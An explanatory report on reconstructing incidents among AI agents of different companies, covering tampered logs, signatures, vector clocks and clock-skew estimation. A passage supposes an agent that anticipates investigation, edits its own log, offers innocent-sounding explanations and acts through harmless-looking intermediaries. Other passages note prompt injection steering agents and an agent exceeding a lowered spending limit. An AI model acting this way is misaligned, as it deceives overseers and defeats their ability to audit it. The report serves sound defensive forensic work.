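# Reconstructing what happened across many AI agents owned by different organizations

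## An incident whose records belong to several companies

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages, placing orders or requesting payments. Some companies now let their agents deal with other companies' agents. When something goes wrong between them, an investigator has to work out what happened from records that each company kept separately. The companies' clocks may disagree, each company saw only part of the events, and any of them may be at fault. Computer scientists have studied most of these problems since the late 1970s in networks without AI, and investigators today rely largely on their methods.

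### Agents, operators and logs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. A system that only answers a prompt is not an agent. Agents act through tools, which are other software they can call, such as an ordering system or a payment service.

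The operator is the organization that runs the agent. It chooses the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and it normally keeps the log, a file or database that gains an entry for each event, such as sending a message, receiving one or calling a tool. Each entry usually carries a timestamp, the local machine's clock reading at that moment. The recorder is the component that captures the agent's actions.

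Many operators rent their language model from a vendor, which keeps its own log. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this log records the input, output, time and account of every call to the model. The vendor doesn't see the agent's tools or what the agent does to outsiders, who see its actions but not the model calls behind them.

In mid-2026, agents from different companies still rarely dealt with one another. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organizations deliberately connected agents to each other, even internally. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits. The sample was small and the market changes quickly, but cross-company incidents already happen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face,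 a company that hosts AI models.

### What changes at the company boundary

Inside a single company, administrators can set every machine to the same time source, require every team to write logs in the same format, and read any log. Investigation still isn't easy. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes evaluation teams, corporate security, outside platforms and external assessors who each held different parts of the information. A company's management can at least order its own staff to share what they have, but nobody has that authority over three companies in dispute.

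The companies also have no common clock. Srivastava (2026) points out in *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* that an investigator cannot reliably order events from two platforms without trusting at least one of them to report accurate times. Clocks can be off by seconds, minutes or even hours. Even an error of seconds matters with agents, because they can complete a whole deal before a person could read the first message.

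No one holds a complete record, because each company logs only its own side, and the logs may not fit together. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a supplier that makes an offer, a compliance service that checks it, and a buyer that accepts a later, revised offer. The logs can all be accurate and still not show which version the service checked. The common protocols, Model Context Protocol (which connects agents to tools) and Agent2Agent (which carries messages between agents), leave each application to decide what evidence to keep. The deploying company may also have no access to some material. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the example of text that users supply to the model, which the company may be unable to monitor well enough.

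Lawyers run into the same gap. In a 2026 blog post on liability, Srinivasan imagines an agent built by company X that hands a task to an agent from company Y, which calls on an agent from company Z. A deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan argues that without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) write in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for agent investigations, that "the record is produced by the suspects". They add that legal duties to keep logs assume one operator in control of its own. In Srivastava's example, a retailer's purchasing agent pays a supplier $500,000, and two days later the supplier claims that nobody authorized the transaction. A regulator asks for the full history and finds that each party has its own log, any of which may be incomplete or altered.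 *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) concludes that when one company's agent delegates work to another's, each company can use its log to contain the damage on its own side, but neither log can settle a conflict between the two.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a small experiment that staged a dispute between organizations and tried to resolve it under five logging arrangements. The logs contained the answer in all five, but a neutral third party could verify it in only one, where the system had also published a commitment to the log on a public blockchain. In the other four, the third party had to trust one side's key or server. The dispute was synthetic, and real companies' logs may not contain enough to resolve one.

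### Order, truth and cause

An investigator faces three questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

1. In what order did the events happen?
2. Are the records true and complete?
3. What caused the harm?

If two companies each log an event accurately but nobody has compared their clocks, the records may not show which event came first. Forged logs can also show a clear order for events that never happened.

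People can agree on what happened in an incident and still disagree about what caused it. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realizes partway through the negotiation that the figure should have been $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Even if every log were accurate and everyone agreed on the sequence, people could still argue over whether to blame the buyer's mistake, the permission system, the agent's single check, or the marketplace that closed the sale without asking for confirmation.

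Sardianos and colleagues use slightly different categories: what occurred, what caused it, and who is answerable. Order and truth both belong to the first. Answerability depends on contracts and legal duties as well as facts, and their design does not decide who is answerable.

### How a record goes wrong

Many bad records result from honest faults. A recorder crashes, a disk fills up, or a routine deletion removes last month's entries before anyone knows that they matter. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, notes that it remains unclear how much activity before and after an incident a log has to cover. Clocks also cause unintended errors, which can still favor one side. Clock skew is the difference between two machines' readings of the time at the same moment. If a warehouse's server shows 14:00:00 when its carrier's server shows 14:00:07, the skew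 is seven seconds.

Other records are bad because the operator has something to hide. According to Sardianos and colleagues, whoever controls the recorder can omit, reorder or fabricate entries. Ordinary checks tend to miss two forms of this manipulation.

- Selective logging means leaving some events out of a record that is otherwise accurate. A carrier might hand over every temperature reading from a refrigerated truck except those from the hour when the cooling failed.
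- Equivocation means telling different parties incompatible things about the same record. An auction house might show one bidder a log in which his bid arrived first, and show her rival's lawyer a log in which the rival's did.

Selective logging is hard to catch because every surviving entry is true. Equivocation goes unnoticed until somebody compares the recipients' copies of the log, because each copy looks fine on its own. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder from inside the systems that its owner controls. An outsider can at most ensure that a dishonest record contradicts somebody else's records. They make this argument for a system they have not built, but it does not depend on their particular design.

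Even when the operator is honest, the agent itself can make the record false if it has permission to edit the log, or if the log consists partly of its own reports. Sardianos and colleagues consider an agent that expects a later investigation and acts accordingly. It might give innocent-sounding explanations for its actions, or exert its influence through intermediaries that look harmless. They would therefore place the recorder beyond the agent's reach, and treat the agent's explanations as something to be explained rather than as testimony. An outside attacker who plants instructions in text that the agent reads can also steer the agent, and so gains whatever power the agent has over the log.

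A missing entry could be the result of a full disk, a nervous manager or a misbehaving agent, and an investigator can't tell which from the gap alone.

### Fingerprints and signatures

Most defenses against altered records rest on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, or fingerprint, a short value that a computer calculates from a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same fingerprint. Changing an order from $480,000 to $48,000 changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint.

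Both sides have to give the function exactly the same bytes. Srivastava's proposal for commerce logs therefore fixes the order and encoding of the fields (transaction number, type of event, participant, timestamp, and a fingerprint of the message's contents) so that two companies with the same information calculate the same value. A fingerprint stored beside the record it protects proves little unless someone else has kept an earlier copy of the fingerprint, because anyone who can rewrite the record can also recalculate its fingerprint.

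A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular record, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that record and that key. If the supplier signs a message and later denies having written it, the retailer can produce the signature.

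The supplier may still have signed a false log. Reid and colleagues note that a signature shows that the company committed itself to an account, not that the action happened. The signature also does not prove when the company signed, because the signer can write any time into the record. Eberhardt and Habiba add that a valid signature identifies a key but does not show whether the key's holder had authority to bind the company. Anyone checking an old signature also needs reliable evidence of which key was in force at the time.

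Some widely used signature schemes came under suspicion in December 2026. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies' researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from a US National Security Agency warning that methods based on 256-bit elliptic curves, including the common signature schemes P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda considers RSA and the larger curve P-384 possible stopgaps. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its newer post-quantum standards, which are also meant to withstand quantum computers.

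Someone who can work out a company's private key can sign a forged entry today and date it last year. Once a signature method is broken, an investigator therefore needs other evidence that an old entry signed with it is genuine, such as a copy that another party provably held before the break.

### An order, a cancellation and a payment

In an invented dispute, a retailer, a supplier and a bank each run an agent and keep their own log. The retailer's agent sends an order at 10:00:00.0, and the supplier's agent receives it 0.2 seconds later. The retailer's agent cancels the order at 10:00:03.0, and the cancellation reaches the supplier's agent at 10:00:03.2. The supplier's agent asks the bank's agent for payment at 10:00:05.0, which is 1.8 seconds after it received the cancellation. The bank's agent receives the request at 10:00:05.2 and pays $480,000 at 10:00:06.0.

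The retailer's and the bank's clocks are right. The supplier's clock is 4.0 seconds behind, so every timestamp in the supplier's log is 4.0 seconds too early. The investigator knows none of this and has only the three logs.

Merging the logs and sorting the entries by timestamp gives the sequence in the last column of the table. The supplier's payment request, stamped 10:00:01.0, now comes two seconds before the retailer's cancellation, stamped 10:00:03.0. From those two entries alone, the supplier looks blameless because it seems to have asked for payment while the order still stood. But the merged list also shows both of the retailer's messages arriving before they were sent, so at least one timestamp must be wrong, and the list does not show which company recorded it.

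| Event | What happened | True time | Timestamp in the log | Place when sorted by timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Retailer sends order | 10:00:00.0 | 10:00:00.0 | 3 |
| S1 | Supplier receives order | 10:00:00.2 | 09:59:56.2 | 1 |
| R2 | Retailer sends cancellation | 10:00:03.0 | 10:00:03.0 | 5 |
| S2 | Supplier receives cancellation | 10:00:03.2 | 09:59:59.2 | 2 |
| S3 | Supplier requests payment | 10:00:05.0 | 10:00:01.0 | 4 |
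| B1 | Bank receives payment request | 10:00:05.2 | 10:00:05.2 | 6 |
| B2 | Bank pays $480,000 | 10:00:06.0 | 10:00:06.0 | 7 |

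## Ordering events without a shared clock, from 1978

An investigator who can't trust the timestamps can still rely on two facts. Each participant's own events happen in sequence, and nobody receives a message before it is sent. Lamport (1978) used these facts in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* to develop a method for ordering events on many computers without knowing the time of day.

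### Happened-before

Lamport treats each participant as a sequence of events. An event *a* happened before an event *b* in any of three cases, and in no others:

1. *a* and *b* belong to the same participant, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* happened before some event *c*, and *c* happened before *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

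In the dispute between the retailer, the supplier and the bank, the retailer sent the cancellation (R2) before the supplier received it (S2), because a message links the two events. The supplier's own events are in a known order, and it received the cancellation before it requested payment (S3). So the retailer sent the cancellation before the supplier requested payment. This argument doesn't use clock readings, so the supplier's clock being four seconds slow doesn't affect it, and neither would a much larger error.

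"Happened before" means that one event could have influenced another, whether or not it did, so Schwarz and Mattern prefer the term "causality" in their 1994 survey, *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*. "Concurrent" events can happen at different times. The supplier received the order (S1) 2.8 seconds before the retailer sent the cancellation, but the two events are concurrent because no message from the supplier had reached the retailer by then. Lamport had relativity in mind, according to a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. In special relativity, observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other.

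The order also depends on what counts as an event. Lamport points out that the receipt of a message could mean the moment the machine registers it or the moment a program deals with it. If S2 marks only the cancellation's arrival at the supplier's server, the supplier could argue that its agent asked for payment before reading the cancellation.

### One number per event

A logical clock is a counter used to order events without measuring time. Each participant raises its counter between any two of its own events and attaches the current value to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it raises its counter above both the counter's current value and the value attached to the message.

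If the counters start at zero and rise as little as the rules allow, the order (R1) gets the number 1 and its receipt (S1) gets 2. The cancellation (R2) also gets 2, because it is the retailer's second event and the retailer has received no messages. The supplier's counter is at 2 when the cancellation arrives with 2 attached, so that receipt (S2) gets 3. The payment request (S3) gets 4, its receipt by the bank (B1) gets 5, and the payment (B2) gets 6.

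These rules guarantee that if one event happened before another, it has the smaller number, but an event with a smaller number didn't necessarily happen first. Suppose the supplier's agent had also checked its stock at 10:00:00.5, just after it received the order. The stock check would be numbered 3. The cancellation is numbered 2, even though it came two and a half seconds later and could not have influenced the stock check.

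Lamport wanted the numbers mainly so that computers could agree on a single sequence, for example to decide whose turn it was to use a shared resource. A fixed ranking of the participants orders events with equal numbers. Any sequence works for taking turns if everyone uses the same one, but an investigator can't tell from it which parts are arbitrary. S1 and R2 both have the number 2, so a ranking that puts the retailer first would wrongly list the cancellation before the supplier's receipt of the order.

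The same caution applies to recordings of AI agents. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes SymTrace, a tool for debugging groups of agents. SymTrace records the order in which the agents' operations crossed a monitored boundary. The dependencies between operations would often permit other orders, so the recording preserves one of several possible sequences. Three companies in dispute don't even have a common boundary at which to record.

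### One counter per participant

Participants can tell which events are concurrent by using vector clocks. Each participant keeps a list of counters, one for every participant including itself. Fidge published the method in 1988 in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, and Friedemann Mattern presented it at a workshop the same year. The two apparently did not know of each other's work, according to *Who invented vector clocks?* (2023). Schwarz and Mattern trace similar lists to database research in the early 1980s.

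In the version that Schwarz and Mattern give, all counters start at zero and the participants follow three rules:

1. At each of its events, a participant adds one to its own counter.
2. It attaches the whole list to every message it sends.
3. When it receives a message, it also compares its list with the attached one, counter by counter, and keeps the larger value each time.

For example, suppose the counters are in the order retailer, supplier, bank, and the supplier's list is (1,1,0) before the cancellation arrives carrying (2,0,0). The supplier adds one to its own counter, which gives (1,2,0). It then keeps the larger value in each position of the two lists, which gives (2,2,0).

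| Event | What happened | Lamport's number | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Retailer sends order | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| S1 | Supplier receives order | 2 | (1,1,0) |
| R2 | Retailer sends cancellation | 2 | (2,0,0) |
| S2 | Supplier receives cancellation | 3 | (2,2,0) |
| S3 | Supplier requests payment | 4 | (2,3,0) |
| B1 | Bank receives payment request | 5 | (2,3,1) |
| B2 | Bank pays $480,000 | 6 | (2,3,2) |

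One event happened before another exactly when their lists differ and no counter in the first event's list is higher than the matching counter in the second's. If each list has at least one counter higher than its match in the other, the events are concurrent.

The cancellation has the vector clock (2,0,0) and the payment request has (2,3,0). None of the cancellation's counters is higher than the request's matching counter, so the cancellation happened before the request, regardless of the times on the companies' clocks. The sorted timestamps made the supplier look blameless, but this order of events rules out that defense. The supplier's receipt of the order has (1,1,0). Its first counter is lower than the cancellation's and its second is higher, so the two events are concurrent.

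Only two of the 5,040 possible orderings of the seven events fit these lists, and they differ in whether S1 or R2 comes first. The vector clocks can't determine which did, even though the two events were 2.8 seconds apart. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) studies the same problem among programs that share memory. The user wants to know whether one operation finished before another began, but a timestamping method inside the system can construct only the happened-before relation.

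Companies that want to compare their lists need to use the same rules. In Fidge's original version, the receiver normally sets the sender's counter one higher than the value it received, to allow for the message's time in transit. This produces different numbers, which have to be compared in a slightly different way.

### The cost of an exact order

Three counters add almost nothing to a message, but with 10,000 agents every message would carry 10,000 of them. Charron-Bost (1990) proved in *Concerning the size of clocks* that, for any number of participants, some patterns of messages can't be represented correctly with fewer counters than participants. Other patterns need fewer. The dispute, for example, has only one concurrent pair, so two counters per event would have been enough, but nobody could have known that in advance.

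Charron-Bost describes a way to pack the list into a single number by giving each participant its own prime, raising each prime to that participant's entry in the list, and multiplying the results. With 2 for the retailer, 3 for the supplier and 5 for the bank, the cancellation's list (2,0,0) becomes 2² = 4, and the payment request's list (2,3,0) becomes 2² × 3³ = 108. Since 4 divides 108, the cancellation happened before the request. The supplier's receipt of the order becomes 2 × 3 = 6, and neither 4 nor 6 divides the other, so the cancellation and the receipt are concurrent. The numbers soon become enormous, and Schwarz and Mattern expect them to be at least as clumsy as the lists they replace.

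Another approach is to send only the counters that have changed since the last message to the same recipient. Schwarz and Mattern say that this typically saves a lot of bandwidth. But someone who holds only two of these messages may be unable to tell from the shortened lists whether one could have influenced the other, and so may be unable to order them.

Engineers can also use clocks that make some errors. Torres-Rojas and Ahamad (1999), in *Plausible clocks*, proposed clocks that stay the same size however many participants there are, but sometimes report an order between concurrent events. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a false-positive probability below 1 in 10,000 for a compact clock for AI computing clusters, with 16,384 participants. This is probably accurate enough for finding a fault in a data center, but in a legal dispute the losing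 side could argue that the order reported in its case was one of the errors.

### Agents that come and go

Vector clocks also need a list of participants. An agent may start a dozen helper agents for one task and end them a minute later. Fidge allowed for new participants by letting the list grow and treating a missing counter as zero, but the counters of participants that have ended stay in the list. Each new participant also needs a unique identifier. In *Interval Tree Clocks* (2008), Almeida, Baquero and Fonte argued that this is hard to manage when participants are numerous and changing, and harder still when the network splits into parts that can't communicate.

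Interval tree clocks start with one participant that holds the whole interval from 0 to 1. To create a second participant, it gives away part of its interval. *A short introduction to Interval Tree Clocks* (2017) describes the history of events as a curve over the interval. A participant records an event by raising the curve somewhere over its own share, and combines two histories by taking the higher curve at every point. One event happened before another if its curve is never above the other's and the two curves differ.

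A retailer's agent could give half of its interval to a helper that compares prices. The helper records its events over that half. When the helper finishes, the agent takes the half back, keeps the combined curve, and can give the same half to the next helper. The size of a timestamp therefore depends more on how many participants are active than on how many have ever existed.

This has two drawbacks for an investigation across companies. The shares have to come from one original interval, so the retailer, the supplier and the bank would have to agree on a starting point before they did business. The same share can also pass from one helper to another, so the timestamp doesn't identify who acted, and the logs have to record that separately.

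### Vector clocks in agent workflows

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses vector clocks to control agents while they work. In the main example, several agents review a change to a program. One runs tests, another looks for security flaws, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. The tests pass, and the committer receives the result. A later check fails, but the committer makes its decision before the message about the failure arrives.

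Causal Past Logic is a language for writing rules about what an agent could have known when it made a decision. The committer's rule allows the merge because news of the failed test had not reached the committer. A log sorted by sending time would put the failure before the decision, and an investigator relying on that log might wrongly conclude that the committer had ignored the failure.

Such rules require every message to carry the sender's vector clock and the latest values the sender knows for selected facts about the other agents. The receiver compares clocks to decide whether its own information about each agent or the sender's is more recent. In the dispute, the bank could have had a rule against paying for an order whose latest known status at the retailer was "canceled". The supplier's payment request would have carried that status to the bank, even though the retailer and the bank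 never exchanged a message, and the bank's agent would have refused to pay.

Bollig proved that each agent's local calculation matches the rule's formal definition, and checked the proof in the programming language Lean. Evaluating the code-review rule took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, the added data, which included stored facts as well as clocks, grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17.0 kilobytes with 32.

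The proof assumes that each receiver gets exactly the data that the sender's monitor produced. All the agents run in one framework, ZipperGen, and the proof does not cover participants that lie. A dishonest supplier could attach (1,3,0) to its payment request instead of (2,3,0), which would make the request look concurrent with the cancellation. The method suits agents run by one operator better than agents run by three companies that may end up in court.

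### Rebuilding the order from ordinary logs

Most logs contain no vector clocks, but an investigator can often calculate them afterwards. The investigator first orders each participant's events separately, preferably by sequence number. Timestamps also work if the machine's clock ran steadily, even if it was wrong, because an error of 4.0 seconds in every entry leaves their order unchanged. They are unreliable if someone set the clock back partway through. Under Lamport's definition, each participant does one thing at a time, so if an agent handles several conversations at once, it is safer to treat each conversation as a separate participant. Otherwise, the investigator may read influence into the accidental order of unrelated entries.

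The second step is to match every receipt to the sending of the same message. A shared message number makes this easy. Without one, the investigator can compare fingerprints of the contents, but identical messages, such as an order and its automatic retry, may be impossible to tell apart. A message with no recorded receipt may have been lost or may still be on its way. A receipt with no recorded sending means that a record is missing or false, or that the investigator has made a wrong match. A loop, in which an event appears to happen before itself, means the same.

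Once receipts have been matched with sendings, Schwarz and Mattern's procedure starts at the event in question and goes back to the same participant's previous event and, if the event is a receipt, to the matching sending as well. It repeats this from each event it reaches, counting each event once, including the first, and totals the events for each participant. From the bank's receipt of the payment request (B1), it reaches the supplier's three events and then the retailer's two. The totals are 2 for the retailer, 3 for the supplier and 1 for the bank, so B1 gets (2,3,1), the same list that a vector clock would have recorded. The work grows in proportion to the number of events in B1's past.

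Agents can prepare with less data by attaching one number to each message, the sender's count of its own events. Schwarz and Mattern credit this method to Fowler and Zwaenepoel. The bank would record that the payment request was the supplier's third event, and the supplier would record that the cancellation was the retailer's second. An investigator can then follow these references backwards to fill in the rest of the vectors.

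Both methods need every log along the path. If the supplier withheld or lost its log, the retailer's and the bank's logs would have no message in common, and the cancellation would look concurrent with the payment. With full vector clocks, the bank would already have the payment request with (2,3,0) attached. The 2 shows that news of the retailer's second event had reached the supplier, and the retailer's log identifies that event as the cancellation. If the attached numbers are correct, the investigator can establish the order without the supplier's log.

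### Influence outside the recorded messages

Lamport also described how logical clocks can give an order that users know is wrong. Someone submits request A on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who submits request B on a different computer. Request B may still get the smaller number and be ordered first. Lamport called this "anomalous behavior". Because the computers have no record of the call, no method that uses only their own events can guarantee the right order. Vector clocks would show the two requests as concurrent.

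The telephone is a hidden channel, a way for participants to influence one another that the records do not cover. If the records are honest, a missing message can make ordered events look concurrent, but it can't make concurrent events look ordered. An investigator can therefore rely on a finding that the cancellation happened before the payment request, even if other messages are missing. A finding that two events are concurrent means only that the records show no connection between them.

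Vector clocks were designed for programs that communicate only by messages. Schwarz and Mattern's model rules out shared memory. AI agents don't fit this description well, because they can read and act on almost any text. One agent may write to a shared file, a cache or a web page, and another may read it hours later with no message sent between them.

Suppose the supplier's agent received the order and then changed the delivery date on the supplier's public website, and the retailer's agent canceled because it saw the new date. The receipt of the order would have led to the cancellation, but the vector clocks would still show the two events as concurrent, and the cancellation would appear unrelated to the supplier.

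One of Lamport's two remedies is to bring the missing information into the system. The person who submits request A could tell the friend its number, and the friend could ask for a higher number for request B. For agents that share files, the equivalent is to log each write as sending a message and each read as receiving one, along with the file's version. *Token Coherence* (2026), a design for agents that keep copies of shared documents, does part of this by using one counter per agent to order writes. By default, however, it only tracks versions of each document separately, so if an agent reads a contract and then changes a price list because of it, the version numbers may not connect the two documents. The design supports full vector clocks, which would record the connection, but doesn't require them. Public web pages are harder to track because a site's owner may not keep old versions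 or know which agents have read the pages.

Lamport's other remedy is to use real clocks that agree closely enough. Suppose that any two clocks always differ by less than ε, that each runs fast or slow by less than a fraction κ, and that influence always takes longer than μ to get from one participant to another. The timestamps will then put every cause before its effect, including effects that travel by telephone or web page, if

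ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

Since κ is tiny for ordinary computer clocks (Lamport gives about one part in a million), the clocks have to agree to within roughly the shortest time in which one participant can influence another. In the dispute, messages take 0.2 seconds and the supplier's clock is 4.0 seconds behind, which is about twenty times the allowable error.

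## Clock error in investigations, from the 2003 blackout to today's trading rules

Lamport's condition sets how closely companies' clocks need to agree. After an incident, investigators usually find that the clocks didn't agree that closely, and have to work out how wrong each one was.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

A power failure that began in Ohio spread within minutes across the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Many utilities, power plants and grid operators each held part of the evidence. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) counts more than 800 events, such as lines disconnecting and generators shutting down. Most happened between 4:06 and 4:12 p.m., and the investigators had to work out their order before they could analyze anything else.

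Most of the data carried timestamps, but some were wrong. According to the U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), some companies had not set their clocks to the national time standard. Some recording computers had also become backlogged, and a computer that stamps an event late records the wrong time even if its clock is accurate.

The investigators started with events that had reliable timestamps, then used these to time other events by comparing records from several sources. For example, if two stations recorded the same disturbance forty seconds apart and one had a reliable clock, the investigators could correct the other station's records by forty seconds. This worked partly because a disturbance shows up in many companies' instruments at almost the same moment. A message between two agents, by contrast, usually leaves only two records,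 one at each end.

Four weeks after the blackout, the task force published a first timeline, when it still didn't know the exact second of some events. The timeline put the loss of the Sammis-Star line, which cut the last 345-kilovolt path from eastern to northern Ohio, at 4:06:03 p.m. The final report put the loss six seconds earlier.

Robertson and Boston, two power engineers writing in 2023, say that the full reconstruction of the 2003 blackout took three months and that clocks in different control areas were several minutes apart. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronized recorders at every type of facility whose data an investigator might need, and considered the cost modest. After a 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, investigators with synchronized measurements reconstructed the sequence in eight hours. That blackout was much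 smaller, so better clocks may not explain the whole difference.

### How a computer estimates its clock error

A clock's offset is how far its reading differs from a reference clock's at a given moment. Its drift is how fast the offset changes. A clock that loses ten parts in a million falls 0.86 seconds behind each day, and would take between four and five days to reach the supplier's 4.0 seconds if uncorrected.

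Most computers correct their clocks by asking a time server through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which David Mills developed in the 1980s. The server's answer is already out of date when it arrives, so the protocol uses four readings to allow for the journey. The computer notes when it sends the request (T1) and when it receives the reply (T4) on its own clock. The server notes when it receives the request (T2) and when it sends the reply (T3) on the server's clock. Then

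estimated offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2).

Suppose the supplier's machine sends a request when its clock reads 09:00:00.0. The server's clock reads 09:00:04.2 when the request arrives, and the server replies at once. The reply reaches the supplier when its clock reads 09:00:00.4. The server's reading is 4.2 seconds ahead of the supplier's first reading and 3.8 seconds ahead of its second. The average of these differences, 4.0 seconds, is how slow the supplier's clock is.

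The estimate is exact because each leg took 0.2 seconds. If the request had taken 0.3 seconds and the reply 0.1, the differences would have been 4.3 and 3.9, and the estimate would have been 4.1. The computer can't distinguish the two cases, because the round trip takes 0.4 seconds in both. But neither leg can take negative time, so if the server's clock is right, the error is at most half the round-trip delay, which is 0.2 seconds here.

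NTP typically keeps clocks within 0.5 to 2 milliseconds, according to *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*. That is too imprecise for an AI data center, where many operations take microseconds. In a test on five machines, timestamps from NTP-synchronized clocks reversed the true order in 45 percent of 100,000 probes. Messages between companies' agents take much longer, so NTP would usually be accurate enough for them if every company ran it properly.

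An investigator can't assume that different organizations' clocks agreed. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detectors use timestamps, cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only 74 percent were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Servers may keep better time now, but an ordinary timestamp doesn't include an estimate of its error, so a time from a badly wrong clock looks the same as an accurate one.

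### How slow was the supplier's clock?

The messages in the three logs allow a similar calculation. The supplier's log records the cancellation arriving at 09:59:59.2, 3.8 seconds before the retailer's log records sending it. Since a message can't arrive before it is sent, the supplier's clock was at least 3.8 seconds behind the retailer's.

The payment request puts an upper limit on how slow the supplier's clock was. The supplier stamped the request 10:00:01.0, and the bank received it at 10:00:05.2 by the bank's clock. The request can't have arrived before it was sent, so the supplier's clock was at most 4.2 seconds behind the bank's. If the retailer's and the bank's clocks agree, the supplier's was between 3.8 and 4.2 seconds behind both.

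The investigator can now correct the payment request's timestamp by adding 3.8 to 4.2 seconds. The true time is between 10:00:04.8 and 10:00:05.2, well after the retailer sent the cancellation at 10:00:03.0. The earlier limit comes from the retailer's and the supplier's logs alone, so the supplier can't dispute this conclusion by arguing that the bank's clock was wrong.

The vector clocks had already put these two events in order. The corrected timestamps also place the supplier's receipt of the order (S1) before the retailer's cancellation (R2), two events that the vector clocks left concurrent. S1 falls between 10:00:00.0 and 10:00:00.4, at least 2.6 seconds before R2. This result depends on the bank's clock, but it would hold unless that clock was at least 2.6 seconds behind the retailer's.

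Some questions can be answered without correcting for clock error. The supplier's log shows 1.8 seconds between receiving the cancellation and requesting payment, and a constant clock error doesn't change that gap. The gap could matter in an argument over whether the supplier's agent had time to react.

These calculations assume that nobody falsified the timestamps, the investigator matched the messages correctly, and the supplier's clock ran steadily for those few seconds. More messages can narrow the range, because the fastest one in each direction gives the tightest limit. A drifting clock moves the limits gradually over several days. A sudden jump suggests that a person or program reset the clock.

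According to Heinzl and Nissl, timestamps from different clocks guarantee the order of two events only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' maximum errors, so that the ranges of possible times do not overlap. The error should include rounding, so a log that drops fractions of a second adds almost a second of uncertainty.

The range for the payment request reaches 10:00:05.2, when the bank received it. The times alone therefore don't show that the supplier sent the request before the bank received it. An investigator also needs evidence that both records refer to the same message, because a message can't arrive before it is sent.

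Security tools often omit this uncertainty. Heinzl and Nissl searched the literature in October 2026 and found that some early systems for combining security alerts stated assumptions about clocks. But current detectors that build graphs of a computer's recorded activity don't state any limit on clock error. An investigator who uses one to order events on several machines has no stated limit on how close two timestamps can be before their order becomes unreliable.

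### Clocks with built-in uncertainty

A system can also calculate the uncertainty while running. In 2012 Google described TrueTime, the clock service for its Spanner database. When a program requests the time, TrueTime returns the earliest and latest possible times.

Google equips its time servers with GPS receivers or atomic clocks, which tend to fail for different reasons. In the 2012 design, each ordinary machine checked several time servers every 30 seconds. Between checks, it allowed for clock drift by adding 200 microseconds each second to the uncertainty on either side of its estimated time. That uncertainty rose from about 1 millisecond to about 7, then fell after the next check.

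Spanner gives each transaction a timestamp no earlier than the latest that the current time could be. It then waits until the earliest that the current time could be is past that timestamp before letting anyone see the result. If the uncertainty is 4 milliseconds either way, the wait is about 8 milliseconds. Any transaction that starts after the first one finishes therefore gets a later timestamp, even if the two are connected only by a hidden channel, such as a telephone call. Transactions that overlap in time may get timestamps in either order.

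The guarantee depends on the ranges being right. Google can ensure that they are because it runs all the machines, but the retailer doesn't control the supplier's. A correct range for the supplier's clock would have to extend at least 4.0 seconds either way, so every transaction would have to wait about 8 seconds.

Hybrid logical clocks avoid the wait. Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues proposed them in 2014 as a combination of Lamport's counters and ordinary NTP-synchronized clocks. Each timestamp has two parts. The first, *l*, is the latest clock reading that the participant knows of, either from its own clock or from messages. The second, *c*, is a counter that separates events with the same *l*. The participants follow two rules:

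1. For a sending or an internal event, the participant sets *l* to the later of its previous *l* and its own clock's reading. If *l* stays the same, it adds one to *c*. Otherwise, it sets *c* to zero.
2. For a receipt, it sets *l* to the latest of its previous *l*, the message's *l* and its own clock's reading. It then checks whether its previous *l* or the message's *l* equals the new one. If so, it takes the matching *c*, or the larger one if both match, and adds one. If neither matches, it sets *c* to zero.

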